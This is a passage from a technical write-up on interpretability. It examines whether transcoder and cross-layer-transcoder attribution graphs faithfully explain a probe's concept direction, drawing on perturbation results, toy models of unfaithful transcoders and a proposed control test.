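Exact sums can also include large terms that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer rewritten as direct weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, with an error term to make the match exact. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight only makes predictions worse. It seems to exist because many connections share a small residual stream. In another case, the largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks came from positions in the text.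 These weights were misleading because position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions summed to a roughly constant value.

Edges into a concept score could mislead. A feature might have a large edge only because its decoder vector happens to overlap with w. That edge would be a real contribution to the score, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the feature to represent the concept.

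### What perturbation tests have found

Part of the 0.72 rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it is built into the method, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers. With attention patterns frozen as well, the direct effect of one feature on another nearly has to match the graph. Indirect effects are more informative. If the graph shows that feature A raises B and B raises C, removing A lowers B more or less automatically, but C may not fall.

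Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test that compares whole activations. They perturbed the original model and the error-corrected replacement in the same way, with attention frozen in both, and measured how the residual stream changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the change. They suspect that the replacement overshoots because its normalisation is frozen. Larger dictionaries were no better by this measure, and the largest seemed slightly worse.

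A cosine of 0.8 for the whole residual stream doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction along a particular direction. Suppose the real change has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along the predicted change and 0.6 along a perpendicular direction. A probe that reads the perpendicular direction would move by 0.6, but the replacement model would predict no movement. For other probes, the prediction would be more accurate than average. The probe's depth matters too, since the predicted effect of a layer 2 feature can go wrong in many more layers on the way to a probe at layer 22 than to one at layer 5.

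These results fit the researchers' view that the graphs may be broadly right while many of their finer predictions fail. In their case studies, they usually perturbed groups of related features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength before the output changed.

### A transcoder that memorises

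Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The toy network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs almost exactly recovers the original network's ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero. Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and writes the matching output. The original network has no such feature, but using one feature in place of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

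A made-up example shows how this would affect a concept score. Suppose the probe reads only the first output, and the extra feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On the repeated input, the feature's strength is 1 and the score is 1, which is correct, and there is no error node. But the graph traces the score equally to all three inputs, although only the first affects it in the real network. If x₂ falls to 0.5, the real score stays at 1 and the replacement's falls to 0.5.

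Olah argues that this is a risk of switching from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what an activation contains, so a poor dictionary may be hard to use but won't misrepresent a computation. A transcoder models how the MLP gets from input to output, but it may learn a different way from the one the MLP uses. Each transcoder has to match the real model after every layer, which limits how far the two can diverge.

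Olah suggests penalising the difference between the two Jacobians, F and G, during training. In the toy network, this removed the memorising feature, although some others remained slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the MLP's Jacobian contains small traces of those concepts, and a clean dictionary should leave them out. Olah describes the note as preliminary.

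Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this match in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, and almost all of it came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 by themselves and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Given Olah's argument, it is hard to say how bad a score of 0.3 is. The score of 0.05 is a clearer sign of a poor match, because it suggests that most of the dictionary's other features have little to do with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

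Neuron-like features are common in late layers but rare in early ones, so the graph for an early-layer probe may consist mostly of the features with the least support. But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only infinitesimal changes, and removing a feature is a large change. A feature can match the MLP poorly at one point and still predict the effect of a larger change.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed in which the true vectors are known, provides more encouraging evidence. The output vectors that transcoders learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, compared with 0.465 for SAE decoder vectors. However, a similarity of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

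For a given concept direction, it is enough to compare FᵀJ w and GᵀJ w, the direction carried back through the real MLP and through its transcoder, rather than the whole Jacobians. Each vector takes one backward pass to compute. If the two point in very different directions at a layer that contributes a lot to the score, there is little reason to trust the graph below that layer.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

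Matching the model one layer at a time is a weaker safeguard for a CLT, because its features can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from February 2026, argues that training rewards CLTs for using these direct writes to skip steps in the model's computation.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

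e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly.

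Deleting e shows the difference. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network computes e = 1 and g = 1, so i = 1. If a researcher deletes e before the second layer receives it, the network computes i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT graph predicts that i stays at 1, because a first-layer feature wrote it directly from the inputs. A concept score that reads i would therefore have an exact trace with no error nodes, but the trace would omit the intermediate step the network used to compute i.

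The argument about incentives is that the sparsity penalty increases less when an existing feature writes to more layers than when new features become active. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a concatenated length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write such a vector to one layer have lengths that total 9.

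The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way showed no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers of an openly available CLT, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers.

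The two kinds of dictionary can also give different explanations. When Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell", per-layer transcoders show general features for lists of present-tense verbs alongside features for the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and looks like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, both there and in an invented licence that it could not have memorised. This effect outside memorised text is evidence for the per-layer account. The researchers concede that they don't know the true mechanism, and that some of the structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

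Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar difference on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed the Copenhagen features into its first layer. They acknowledged that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the real model contains this chain.

One reader who replied to the argument online wanted to see inputs outside the training set on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, since unfaithfulness seemed to matter only if it leads to wrong predictions. One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful but answered that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. Correct predictions are enough for someone who only wants to know when a probe will be active, but changing the model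 requires knowing which intermediate steps exist, as the deletion of e shows.

Another reader thought the licence example might show only that the CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. A third reader had already tried the proposed remedy, penalising each layer's decoder separately, in CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This weakens the explanation based on joined decoder lengths, though an extra decoder vector might still add less to the training loss than an extra feature for other reasons. The toy network also has only 16 inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn.

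Shabalin and Piotrowski offer some preliminary support for this worry. In open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

If CLTs do favour early layers, some findings about concept directions need rechecking. Palit and colleagues, who used open CLTs, interpret the two first-layer features that best predicted toxicity scores as part of a circuit that the model uses early. But a CLT that moves computation into its first layers would produce a similar result. Tracing the same probe through the existing per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B would help distinguish between these explanations.

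### A test for a particular direction

No general result about transcoders can settle whether a particular graph explains a particular direction, but a researcher can test this by changing something upstream in the real model and measuring the scores w · x, ŵ · x and r · x at the probe. The changes in ŵ · x and r · x always add up to the change in w · x, and the test depends on how much each contributes.

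The three-dimensional example shows why all three are needed. Suppose an earlier feature drives both the feature that writes (5, 0, 0) and the MLP activity behind the error (0, 5, 0). Removing the earlier feature from the real model then lowers the score of w by 7, that of ŵ by 4 and that of r by 3. A graph traced from ŵ predicts a fall of 4, which is correct for the approximation ŵ but not for the direction w. A graph traced from w also predicts a fall of 4, because its error node has no inputs, but it does show that 3 units of the score have no traced source.

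Some agreement between w and ŵ is inevitable because the two vectors are similar, so the test needs a control. Let c be the cosine similarity between w and ŵ, and let q be a random vector of length one, perpendicular to w. The vector

u = c²w + c√(1 − c²) q

has the same length as ŵ and is equally close to w. If c is 0.8, for instance, u is 0.64w + 0.48q. The researcher measures the change in u · x after each perturbation, for many choices of q. If ŵ tracks the changes in w no better than these random vectors do, the match comes from closeness alone and the choice of features has added nothing. As with coverage, a stricter control would make q from the difference between the averages of two arbitrary sets of texts, after removing the part along w.

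The possible outcomes call for different remedies:

- **The changes in w match the graph's predictions, and r barely moves.** The approximation is good enough for these prompts, and its list of features can stand in for the direction.
- **The changes in ŵ match the predictions, but r moves a lot.** The graph explains the approximation. The researcher should trace w instead, or extend the list.
- **Even the changes in ŵ don't match.** The dictionary is wrong about the upstream mechanism, or attention has changed. Repeating the test with frozen attention patterns would separate the two, and a longer list of features wouldn't help in either case.

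A CLT feature writes to several layers, and adding its effect at each one may count it twice, because the later effects may partly result from the earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the changed MLP outputs once and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. If that layer is the probe's own and attention is frozen, the concept score must change by exactly the feature's direct edge, so the test can't fail. The fixed range should end well below the probe's layer so that the real MLPs in between can respond.

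Features with large edges to ŵ are the most likely to confirm the approximation, so the set to perturb should also include features with large edges to r and some random active features. All of these still come from the dictionary under test. Changing a word of the prompt or switching off an attention head doesn't depend on the dictionary, so either could reveal a cause of the concept score for which the dictionary has no feature.
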